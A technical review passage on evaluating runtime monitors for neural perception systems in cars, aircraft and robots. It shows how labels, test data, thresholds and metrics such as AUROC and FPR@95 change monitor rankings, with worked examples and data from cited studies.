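Across 72 simulations with changing light, rain, snow and fog, the monitor with the highest detection rate at one setting detected 405 of 526 positive windows, or 77%. It raised false alarms in about 12% of the negative windows, compared with 4.6% in familiar conditions. Only 28% of its alarms in the changed conditions were correct.

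Two features of the method make these figures harder to interpret. First, after a false alarm, Stocco and colleagues left out any further false alarms that followed directly, because the car would already have been recovering. The number of negative windows therefore depends on the threshold, with 8,649 at this setting and 11,827 at a stricter one. Second, moving the positive window further from the crash made prediction only slightly harder, but they warn that this may be because they worsened the weather gradually, so the images already looked unusual long before a crash. A monitor that only detected bad weather could do well on such a test.

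More recent studies count false alarms per unit of driving time. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses overlapping three-second windows, so one dangerous situation produces several positive frames in a row, and it therefore groups these frames into events. Its monitor detected 33.6% to 54.0% of collision episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, and 70.9% to 83.9% at one every 30 seconds. The test data covered only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

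*BATON* (2026) does report results at that rate, but for a different event, a driver taking over from an automated system. The best model detected 28% of takeovers. Drivers can take over for reasons other than danger, so a takeover is weaker evidence of failure than a crash.

The unit of counting can also change a single monitor's false-alarm rate. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), an alarm was false in 5.3% of short intervals and in 10.0% of the longer windows that contained them. At a stricter threshold, the alarm detected 33.1% of 308 takeovers, but it detected only 19.8% of them at least one second in advance.

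The best monitor can also depend on whether it is judged on early warning or accurate classification. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that interpret both images and text on recordings from three robot case studies. Qwen was the best overall at classifying situations as safe or unsafe, but InternVL was better at warning early in several configurations.

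## How the choice of label changes which monitor wins

Changing the label can reverse the ranking of two monitors, even if the network, frames and alarms stay the same. In a made-up example, two monitors check 1,000 frames from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The evaluator knows which frames come from conditions missing from the training images, and which position estimates have errors above a contract's fixed bound.

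| Group | Frames | Flagged by monitor A | Flagged by monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, within the bound | 850 | 0 | 9 |
| Familiar, beyond the bound | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Novel, within the bound | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Novel, beyond the bound | 30 | 30 | 25 |

Monitor A is a perfect novelty detector, like the one Guérin and colleagues simulated. Monitor B mostly flags large errors, whatever the conditions. The next table shows how the same alarms score under each label.

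| Label | Positives | A: detection rate | A: false-alarm rate | B: detection rate | B: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 130 | 100% | 0% | 27% | 2.8% |
| Contract | 50 | 60% | 10.5% | 80% | 2.0% |

A catches more positives and raises fewer false alarms than B on novelty labels, and the reverse is true on contract labels. The winner under each label therefore does not depend on how the evaluator weighs missed positives against false alarms.

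The two labels agree on 880 of the frames. On these, A makes no mistakes and B makes 14, so A is slightly better. The labels disagree on the other 120, which are the familiar frames beyond the bound and the novel frames within it. Under the contract label, A is wrong on all 120 and B on only 15.

An evaluator can estimate roughly how much the choice of label matters by counting the cases on which the labels disagree. The ResNet-34 that Guérin and colleagues tested was right on 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 55.2% of brightened ones. In a test set of 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 from unseen classes, the novelty and error labels would disagree only on the 63 ordinary images that the network gets wrong, about 3% of the set. If the second thousand were brightened images instead, the labels would also disagree on the 552 brightened images that the network gets right, for a total of 615,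 or 31%.

### The test data and the threshold can also change the winner

Published comparisons often change more than the label. Suppose the evaluator keeps the contract label but collects six times as many novel frames, 600 within the bound and 180 beyond it, and each monitor flags the same share of each group as before. A's detection rate rises from 60% to 90% and B's from 80% to 82.5%, so A now catches more of the violations than B, although neither monitor has changed. A's false-alarm rate also rises, to 41%, compared with 5% for B.

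The threshold can also change which monitor wins. Suppose B's threshold is made stricter on the original 1,000 frames, so that it flags 1, 6, 2 and 14 frames in the four groups. Its detection rate on contract labels drops to 40%, below A's 60%, and its false-alarm rate drops to 0.3%. A paper that reported only detection rates would rank A first, but that ranking would mainly reflect how often each monitor raises an alarm.

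To blame a changed ranking on the label, a study therefore has to hold the test data and the thresholds fixed.

### Studies that change the label

In the 2022 paper that introduced safety gain, Guerin and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and built two monitors for it. The network classified 79% of the test images correctly. One monitor used the network's own features, and the other used features from an auto-encoder trained on the same images. Both scored a new image by how unusual its features were for its class, with a threshold that would reject 30% of the training images.

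The test data included the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with altered brightness. Neither the images nor the thresholds depended on the label, so both evaluations scored the same alarms.

On error labels, the auto-encoder monitor had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304, compared with 0.074 and 0.154 for the other monitor. On novelty labels, Guerin and colleagues report that the auto-encoder monitor had a much higher safety gain than the other monitor. It therefore led on safety gain under both labels, though the size of its lead changed. They explain that the auto-encoder's features respond well to brightness but contain no information about what the classifier predicts.

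This is the cleanest of these comparisons, but the monitors were weak. On error labels, the published figures imply that the monitor using the network's own features flagged 23% of the wrong outputs and 23% of the right ones, no better than random alarms. The auto-encoder monitor flagged 57% and 45% respectively. It led in safety gain mostly because it raised more than twice as many alarms, although engineers had set both thresholds by the same rule.

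The 2023 study by Guérin and colleagues is much larger. It compared six monitors in 54 scenarios, made up of 27 test sets and two network architectures:

- **Mahalanobis** uses the Mahalanobis distance as its score.
- **Outside-the-Box** draws boxes around the training features and raises an alarm when a new image falls outside them.
- **Maximum softmax probability** treats an image as suspicious if the network gives its top class a low probability.
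- **Energy** combines the network's raw outputs for all classes into one score.
- **ReAct**, which limits unusually high values in the network's last layer, supplies the remaining two monitors, one paired with softmax probability and one with energy.

For each of the 15 pairs, they ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test under both labels. The test takes the difference between the two monitors' results in each scenario, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether those favouring one monitor outweigh those favouring the other. They counted a difference as significant if the p-value was below 0.05.

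The winners differed between error labels and novelty labels. Outside-the-Box had the highest recall of the six monitors on error labels but not on novelty labels. The benefit of adding ReAct was also clearest on error labels. The paper concludes that comparing monitors on novelty labels is not a reliable way to choose one for catching errors.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the study does not fully separate the label from the threshold. Five of the monitors need a threshold, and the researchers chose the one that gave the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

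F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The best threshold depends on the number of positives. In the brightness example above, the novelty label makes 1,000 of the 2,000 images positive and the error label makes 511 positive. A monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67 on novelty labels and 0.41 on error labels, so raising many alarms is rewarded less under the error label.

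If the researchers chose a new threshold for each label, the five monitors that use one may have raised fewer alarms on some of the error-label tests. Outside-the-Box has no such threshold, so its alarms could not change. It could have moved up the recall ranking partly because of this difference.

The p-values can also make differences look more certain than they are, because the 54 scenarios reuse three base datasets and two architectures and so are not independent. A small p-value shows that one monitor was consistently ahead, but not by how much.

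Jaeger and colleagues also tested the effect of the label, ranking monitors by AUROC, which needs no thresholds. Under novelty labels, misclassified familiar images are negatives, so a monitor's AUROC falls if it gives them high suspicion scores. They compared this convention with leaving those images out of the test.

The largest change came on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, with 40% of the classes held out. The comparison covered 12 scoring methods on a convolutional network and nine on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. On both networks, the method that ranked first when misclassified images counted as negatives fell to eighth when those images were excluded. On the transformer, predictive entropy rose from seventh to first. This makes sense because entropy tends to be high on images that the network gets wrong, and the usual convention of counting those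 images as negatives penalizes high scores on them.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, changing the convention did not change which monitor won in seven of eight tests. The networks were right on 96% to 97% of ordinary SVHN images when trained on all the classes, but on only 76% and 62% of ordinary iWildCam images. When the networks make fewer mistakes on familiar images, the two conventions treat fewer cases differently.

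The fall from first to eighth overstates the difference in performance. With the misclassified images left out, the first and eighth methods on iWildCam differed by only about 0.02 in AUROC for either network. Jaeger and colleagues warn that rankings don't distinguish a near tie from a large gap.

Using an error label would probably have a larger effect than leaving out the misclassified images, because those images would then count as positives and a monitor would score higher for detecting them.

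### Studies that change the test data

In other studies, the winner changes even though the label stays fixed. Jaeger and colleagues always judged methods by whether they caught a classifier's failures, but the best method depended on the source of those failures. The table shows AUROC for two methods on a transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
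|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 0.949 | 0.904 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.928 | 0.861 |
| Unseen classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| Unseen classes from TinyImageNet | 0.953 | 0.983 |
| House numbers from SVHN | 0.988 | 0.976 |

The Mahalanobis distance was better on two of the three sets of unseen classes and worse on everything else. The pattern was similar across their benchmark, which ranked methods mainly by a risk-coverage metric that also accounts for the classifier's accuracy. Mahalanobis came last of the nine methods on ordinary images for five of the six datasets, but first in seven of the 11 tests with unseen classes. A researcher who tested only on unseen classes, as was common at the time, could easily have thought it was the best method.

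They found that no published method beat simple softmax scores across the full range of failures. Even this result depended on numerical precision. A very confident network gives its top class a probability so close to 1 that the computer may round it to exactly 1, and the rounded scores can no longer be ranked. With the usual 32-bit numbers, softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.859 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which would put it behind the Mahalanobis distance. With 64-bit numbers, its AUROC was 0.949, which put it ahead.

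The test data can matter just as much under a novelty label. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 monitors on one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It scored every monitor by AUROC and changed only the kind of novel input. The table gives the results for two of the monitors, GradNorm (which uses the size of the network's gradients) and MDS (which uses the Mahalanobis distance).

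| Novel inputs | GradNorm | MDS |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Rotated digits | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Digits with increased contrast | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0.00 | 1.00 |

GradNorm was the best of all 19 on noise and tied for worst on inverted colours. Its AUROC of zero there means that it separated inverted digits from normal ones almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, rating almost every inverted digit as less suspicious than almost every normal one.

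Averaging does not remove the problem, because which monitor scores higher depends on the rows included. GradNorm averages 0.84 and MDS 0.76 over the first three rows, but over all five, GradNorm averages 0.54 and MDS 0.79. Azeem and colleagues argue for reporting each kind of novel input separately, because a single average can be biased and hide such differences.

### Ordinary and corrupted runway images

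The 2026 runway study by Dario and colleagues is the closest of these to a real perception system. They used error labels throughout and kept the network, the monitors and the monitors' limits fixed while changing the images. Their input-based monitor checks four image properties, and the model-based one checks the network's internal values.

On ordinary images, the model-based monitor nearly matched the other monitor's safety gain at less than half the availability cost. When each was paired with a third monitor that checked the aircraft's position and attitude, both pairs had a safety gain of 0.074, but the availability cost was 0.203 with the model-based monitor and 0.275 with the other.

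They then altered the images in five ways, each at three strengths. The input-based monitor had the higher safety gain in 14 of the 15 cases, often by a wide margin. The exception was medium frosted blur, where the model-based monitor was ahead by only 0.002. The next table converts some of their results into detection and false-alarm rates.

| Images | Wrong outputs | Input-based: detection | Input-based: false alarms | Model-based: detection | Model-based: false alarms |
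|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Slight frosted blur | 27% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Slight brightening | 28% | 85% | 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The input-based monitor flagged right and wrong outputs at rates within 7 percentage points of each other in all 16 sets of images, including those not in the table. In five sets it rejected every image. As with medium fog, it was mostly detecting the corruption, not the network's errors.

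The model-based monitor distinguished errors from correct outputs on ordinary, brightened and foggy images, though it missed most of the errors. Under strong noise it did worse than random alarms, flagging 46% of the correct outputs and only 6% of the incorrect ones. One likely reason is that it checks the internal values behind each box the network draws. When noise hides the runway and the network draws no box, the monitor has nothing to check.

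Rejecting a whole condition can still be useful if the network usually fails in it. The table below combines the published results for ordinary images and strong noise in different proportions.

| Share of images with strong noise | Input-based: detection | Input-based: false alarms | Model-based: detection | Model-based: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 45% | 21% | 15% | 9% |
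| 50% | 84% | 34% | 9% | 15% |

With no noisy images, the model-based monitor is clearly better. When half the images are noisy, the input-based monitor catches about nine times as many errors. Its false-alarm rate is also higher, but by much less than its detection rate.

The best choice therefore depends on how often the camera will encounter such conditions. Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rate on corrupted images because they expect these to be rare. They recommend running the input-based monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then the model-based monitor on the rest. This design is sensible, but if corrupted images are that rare, a test set full of them would exaggerate the value of the input-based monitor.

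### The part played by thresholds

None of these studies changes the threshold alone. The AUROC comparisons don't require choosing a threshold because AUROC covers all of them, while the runway study and the 2022 CIFAR-10 study each run a monitor at one setting based on its training data. Choosing settings this way does not ensure that monitors reject the same share of images. On ordinary runway images, the input-based monitor rejected 19% of all images and the model-based monitor rejected 11%.

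An evaluator could instead set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate and compare how many errors they catch. This would probably increase the model-based monitor's lead on the ordinary runway images, because the input-based monitor would have to raise fewer alarms.

Engineers can tune more than a single threshold. The software from Azeem and colleagues searches for the monitor settings that best meet a chosen goal, such as detecting blurred images while still accepting at least 70% of familiar ones. It uses separate images for tuning and testing. But if engineers tune one monitor for blur and another for noise, then test both on blur, the comparison favors the one tuned for blur. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score on the test set gives a monitor an even greater advantage, because this choice uses labels that nobody would have when setting up a real system.

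### Comparisons with contract and closed-loop labels

A brief literature search found no study that ranks the same monitors on both contract labels and another kind of label. The 1,000-frame example illustrates that the ranking can reverse, but there is no published estimate of how often it does.

Li and colleagues suggest using contracts for monitoring but leave it as future work. They would use the contract's preimage to detect actual or imminent violations of the safety requirement. They also want a way to detect shifts in the perception data, because the evidence that a network conforms to its contract comes from sampled conditions and may not apply elsewhere. A novelty monitor could detect these shifts well and still score badly on contract labels, as monitor A does.

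There is slightly more evidence on labels that take the rest of the system into account. Guerin and colleagues tested only one monitor in each of their pedestrian and drone experiments, so those experiments cannot show whether the label changes which monitor wins. Salvi and colleagues compared five monitors, but their narrow error label left too few positive frames to rank the monitors reliably.

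A simulator could fill much of this gap. It supplies the true position for every frame, so an evaluator can record the network's error, whether the error exceeds the contract's bound, whether the conditions were in the training data, and whether the aircraft would have left the runway. The evaluator needs to record the alarms only once. If researchers published the number of frames and alarms for each combination of labels, as in the first table above, readers could calculate the detection and false-alarm rates under whichever label suited their system.

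## Why AUROC can mislead when false alarms must be rare

AUROC gives equal weight to a monitor's detection rate at every false alarm rate, including many that are too high to be useful in practice. For example, it includes the detection rate at a threshold where the monitor would stop an aircraft on half of all good frames, though no operator would use that threshold.

AUROC is the probability that a random positive gets a higher suspicion score than a random negative. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, rewrite it in a way that makes the averaging visible. Set the threshold at the score t of one positive, record the false-alarm rate there, and repeat for every positive. Then

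AUROC = 1 − the average of FPR(t) over all positives

The two definitions agree because FPR(t) is the probability that a random negative scores above t.

One positive that scores below half of the negatives lowers AUROC as much as 50 positives that each score below 1% of the negatives. But an operator who can accept false alarms on only 0.5% of good frames would miss one positive in the first case and 50 in the second.

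### Two curves that cross

Suppose two monitors have ROC curves with straight segments, where each point is written as (false-alarm rate, detection rate). Monitor A's curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.01, 0.60) to (1, 1). Monitor B's curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.01, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.90) to (1, 1).

| False-alarm rate | A: detection rate | B: detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 5% |
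| 5% | 62% | 43% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% |

B has a higher AUROC than A (0.898 versus 0.795), but A catches twelve times as many positives at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 7%, and A catches more positives at every rate below that.

The formula from McDermott and colleagues shows why B has the higher AUROC. A ranks 60% of the positives above almost every negative but spreads the other 40% evenly among the negatives, where the false-alarm rate averages 50.5%. Those hard positives account for 0.202 of the 0.205 by which A's AUROC falls short of 1. B ranks most of its positives just below the top few percent of negatives, which lowers its AUROC only slightly but makes those positives undetectable at a 1% false-alarm rate.

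*Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) shows a similar pair of curves, where the detector with the larger area is worse at low false-alarm rates. Curves can cross like this only when neither monitor is optimal, because an optimal monitor would have the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate. For novelty labels, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a score equal to the likelihood ratio between novel and familiar inputs would be optimal.

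### False alarms per hour

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If nearly all of them are negatives, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every 10 seconds. Getting down to one false alarm an hour would take a rate of about 0.003%.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate. Suppose one frame in 1,000 violates a perception contract, or 36 frames an hour. The table shows each monitor's results for an average hour.

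| Monitor and setting | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at a 1% false-alarm rate | 22 | 360 | 6% |
| B at a 1% false-alarm rate | 2 | 360 | 0.5% |
| B at a 10% false-alarm rate | 32 | 3,596 | 0.9% |

B reaches a 90% detection rate only by raising one false alarm per second. Even for A, half of the alarms would be right only if its false-alarm rate fell to about 0.06% while its detection rate stayed at 60%. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC in settings where false detections must be controlled, because even a small false-positive rate can mean that many detections are false.

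Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use the same arithmetic to give operators a guarantee. Their monitor watches a robot controlled by a neural network and tries to predict failures. If its detection rate is at least β and its false-alarm rate at most α, then with a base rate of π,

share of alarms that are right ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

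On their simulated tasks, this lower limit was between 58% and 71%, depending on the false-alarm target. It would be much lower for a robot that rarely failed. Suppose β = 60% and α = 10%. If half of all runs fail, at least 86% of alarms are correct, but if one run in 100 fails, the guaranteed share drops to about 6%. Test sets often have a higher failure rate than real operation would. Podolinsky and colleagues, for example, added harder tasks to one of their benchmarks because the robots weren't failing often enough.

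### Frames and alarm episodes

Two consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so if one causes a false alarm, the next probably will too. The 360 false alarms an hour might be 360 separate interruptions or 12 episodes of 30 frames each. These two patterns would affect a driver or a braking system very differently, although the false-alarm rate per frame is the same.

The difference also affects scores for whole recordings. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, a rate of 1% would produce at least one false alarm in about 63% of 10-second recordings. If the same 1% came in 12 three-second episodes an hour, only about 4% of such recordings would contain one.

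*MarMot* (2023), which tests monitors for self-driving vehicles, counts only whether an alarm occurs at any point in a recording, on the assumption that repeated alarms have no further effect. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) smooths the signal first by scoring an object detector over windows of 10 frames, because the detector's accuracy can jump between frames after a trivial change of viewpoint and cause needless alarms.

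Counting episodes shouldn't entirely replace counting frames. An alarm that came on at the start of a drive and never stopped would count as only one false episode. A monitor that flagged 3 frames of a 30-frame violation would have a detection rate of 10% by frames and 100% by episodes. An evaluator can report both the number of false episodes per hour and the share of time spent in alarm. The evaluator also has to say how long a gap must be before the next alarm counts as a new episode.

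Counting by run introduces another problem if successful and failed runs differ in length. *EgoOddball* (2026) tested this with a robot failure detector that used only a clock. Successful runs stopped when the robot finished its task, while failed runs continued to the time limit. The clock raised an alarm once a run had lasted longer than most successful ones. It caught every failure with a false-alarm rate of 7%, and run length alone had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.905 for a real suspicion score. When all runs had the same length, the clock was no better than chance.

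*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for learned controllers, reduces this problem by comparing scores after a fault begins with scores from the same time steps of fault-free runs. A monitor then gains no advantage from a score that simply rises over time.

### Two meanings of "FPR at 95% TPR"

Many papers report AUROC together with the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, often written FPR@95 or FPR95. This fixes an operating point, but papers disagree about which class is positive, so the same name covers two different metrics, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*.

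If normal inputs are called positive, a 95% true-positive rate means that the monitor accepts 95% of normal inputs and raises false alarms on the other 5%. The false-positive rate at that threshold is the share of bad inputs that the monitor misses.

If bad inputs are called positive, a 95% true-positive rate means the monitor catches 95% of them. The false-positive rate at that threshold is the monitor's false-alarm rate.

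Lower is better in both cases, but the two can rank monitors differently, as they do for the made-up curves.

| Meaning of FPR@95 | A | B | Better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases missed at a 5% false-alarm rate | 38% | 57% | A |
| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | 88% | 55% | B |

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulated scores for several imaginary monitors. Two of them had the same AUROC, 84.68%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the first missed 46% of novel inputs and the second missed 80%. But catching 95% of novel inputs required a 61% false-alarm rate with the first and only 46% with the second.

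Both meanings of FPR95 are still in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines it as the share of novel cases accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* uses it for the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, mixes the two conventions. It treats novel images as positives but measures FPR@95 at the threshold where the monitor classifies 95% of familiar images correctly. Read literally, that rate would always be 5%, the share of familiar images misclassified, so the reported figure is presumably the share of novel images missed.

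When a monitor must rarely raise false alarms, the share of errors it misses at a fixed low false-alarm rate is more useful than its false-alarm rate at a fixed high detection rate, because reaching that detection rate may require a setting far too sensitive to use. An evaluator can avoid confusing the two measures by writing "detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate". *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports this figure alongside AUROC and labels it TPR5.

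### Studies that report both figures

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested two real monitors for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. One, ODIN, adjusts the network's input and output to separate familiar images from novel ones, then bases its score on the highest class probability. On photographs of house numbers, ODIN had an AUROC of 89.9%, which many readers would consider good, but it missed 50.9% of the photographs at a 5% false-alarm rate. The other monitor, SNGP, had an AUROC of 99.1% on the same photographs and missed 5.0% at the same false-alarm rate.

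Stocco and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2019 after testing monitors that predict self-driving car crashes from camera images. They tested several kinds of autoencoder and an LSTM, a network that processes sequences of images. The table shows four of these monitors at a looser and a stricter threshold, with rates counted over windows of about three seconds.

| Monitor | AUROC | Looser: detection | Looser: false alarms | Stricter: detection | Stricter: false alarms |
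|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77% | 11.9% | 56% | 5.2% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 56% | 6.1% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72% | 10.6% | 60% | 5.3% |

All four monitors have an AUROC above 0.9, but near a 1% false-alarm rate, the two with results at that rate detected only about a tenth of the crashes. Stocco and colleagues say their predictor became useless at even stricter settings. The simple autoencoder had the lowest AUROC of the four but the highest detection rate near 5% false alarms, where it detected only 20 more of the 526 positive windows than the variational autoencoder did.

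Rahman and colleagues reported AUROC, the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. They counted a window as positive if the object detector's accuracy in it fell below a set limit. Their own monitor did much better than two simpler monitors on all three metrics, but the ranking of the simpler two sometimes depended on the metric. In one test, the monitor that used hand-picked features of the detector's boxes had an AUROC of 0.648, slightly higher than the 0.644 of the monitor that used the detector's internal features. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, the first detected only 21% of the positives, while the second detected 27%.

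A much larger reversal in the same paper is unreliable. With a different object detector, the paper reports an AUROC of only 0.564 for the internal-features monitor, but it also reports that the monitor caught 57.6% of positives at a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% at 47.9%. Any ROC curve through those two points has an area of at least 0.74, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Publishing the whole curve would let readers check for such errors.

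*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann and Holzbach, 2026) measures how a monitor with a low false-alarm rate affects an object detector's recall. The monitor rejects images in which the detector has probably missed a person. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector's recall on people in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed about one in six people in those images.

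The usual 5% false alarm rate is high for a video system. At 10 frames a second, it means about 1,800 false alarms an hour if alarms are counted by frame. Detection results at this rate are weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect errors in a system that can tolerate only a few false alarms a day.

### The case for AUROC

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) disputes the claim that AUROC misleads when positives are rare. It argues that AUROC and precision describe different things, so a high AUROC alongside low precision is not an overestimate. This is correct, and B does rank a random positive above a random negative about 90% of the time. But that figure is not evidence of how B will perform at a 1% false-alarm rate.

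AUROC is also useful when nobody yet knows how a monitor will be used. A new suspicion score may end up in a car, a drone or a hospital, where the acceptable rates of false alarms differ. McDermott and colleagues argue that without a specific use, there is no reason to value correcting one ranking mistake over another, so the metric should treat them equally, as AUROC does.

Another advantage of AUROC is that it does not depend on the base rate. On average, it stays the same if an evaluator discards a random half of the negatives, and random scores give 0.5 at any base rate. This makes AUROC easier to compare across datasets than precision. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the base rate either, so AUROC has no advantage over it in this respect.

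The strongest practical argument for AUROC is that it is steadier on small test sets. Suppose a test set has 1,000 independent negatives and 20 positives. AUROC uses all 20,000 positive-negative pairs, while the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the scores of the ten highest-scoring negatives. Those scores vary between samples, so the threshold's true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. On A's curve, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would cut detection from 60% to 30%. Even with the threshold fixed in advance, catching 12 of the 20 positives is compatible with a true detection rate between about 39% and 78%.

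Choosing the threshold on the same small sample adds a bias. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this by repeatedly drawing samples from a large database of patients. When the best cutoff was chosen separately for each sample, the detection rate was overestimated on average by 6.4 percentage points with samples of 100 people and by 1.8 points with samples of 1,000. The bias arises because the chosen threshold partly fits chance variation in the sample. Perception monitors are a different application, but the same cause applies.

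### How much data a low false-alarm rate requires

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in operation. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent frames is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p ≈ 3 / n

To support a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent negative frames with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one.

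At 10 frames a second, a camera records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but they are far from independent. If a recording contained only one independent observation every three seconds, the evaluator would need 25 hours of recording to get 30,000 independent observations. The right interval depends on how quickly the scene and the monitor's score change. Glare from a low sun, for example, could affect every frame for several minutes.

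In a test by Stocco and colleagues, their LSTM monitor raised no false alarms at the stricter threshold in 23,728 windows recorded in normal conditions. If the windows were independent, the upper limit on the false alarm rate would be about 0.013%. But that many separate 30-frame windows would require about 712,000 frames, and the researchers recorded only 122,432 in normal conditions, so many of the windows must overlap or be counted more than once. The recorded frames would fill about 4,080 separate windows, which raises the limit to about 0.07%.

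Those frames also came from only nine drives of two laps each. If conditions varied mainly between drives, the sample is effectively nine drives without a false alarm, which is consistent with false alarms in up to 28% of drives.

Counting false-alarm episodes per hour makes the requirement easier to see. If these episodes occur independently and a test of T hours contains none, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about 3/T per hour. Showing that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per hour therefore takes about three hours of testing without a false alarm, and showing fewer than one per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours. When some false alarms occur, an evaluator can estimate the uncertainty in the rate by resampling whole drives, which keeps related frames together.

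### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC measures the area under the ROC curve only up to a chosen false-alarm rate, so it is a compromise between a single operating point and the whole curve. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) motivates it with medical examples. Screening tests need a very low false-positive rate, while tests for a fatal disease can allow a slightly higher one if they catch many more cases.

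The result depends on the limit. The table gives the area under each made-up curve, divided by the width of the range so that a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Upper limit on the false-alarm rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 100% (ordinary AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A is ahead for any limit below about 16%. Podolinsky and colleagues use a limit of 40% because they consider a monitor impractical if it raises false alarms in more successful runs than that. They count false alarms per run, so their limit is stricter than 40% of frames would be. Even so, a 40% limit would not change which monitor wins here, and an operator who can accept a false alarm in only one run in 100 would still learn little from it.

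Partial areas can also be confusing because random scores no longer give 0.5. With a limit of 40%, random scores give 0.2 after division by the width. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* describes a standard correction for a limit of b:

standardised area = ½ × [1 + (area − b²/2) / (b − b²/2)]

This restores 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. With a limit of 10%, A scores 0.78 and B 0.70.

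Partial AUROC keeps a version of AUROC's intuitive meaning, although *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* argues that this meaning is lost. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* writes the partial area as the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative and that the negative's score falls in the chosen range. A's 0.59 at a 10% limit is this area divided by the width of the false-positive-rate range, so it is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative from the highest-scoring tenth of negatives.

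A partial area is still an average, so it can hide a difference at the operating point. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a comparison of two ways of reading CT scans. Their detection rates differed significantly at a false-positive rate of 10%, but their partial areas from 0 to 10% did not.

*Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* describes another option, which uses the whole curve but divides the detection rate by the false-alarm rate before taking the area. False-alarm rates from 1% to 10% then get as much weight as those from 10% to 100%. By this measure, A leads 3.7 to 2.9. The measure needs no fixed cutoff, but its values have no simple interpretation.

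### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against the detection rate. The area under it, AUPRC, is approximately the average of the precision measured with the threshold set at each positive's score. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest scores, where a monitor with few false alarms would operate.

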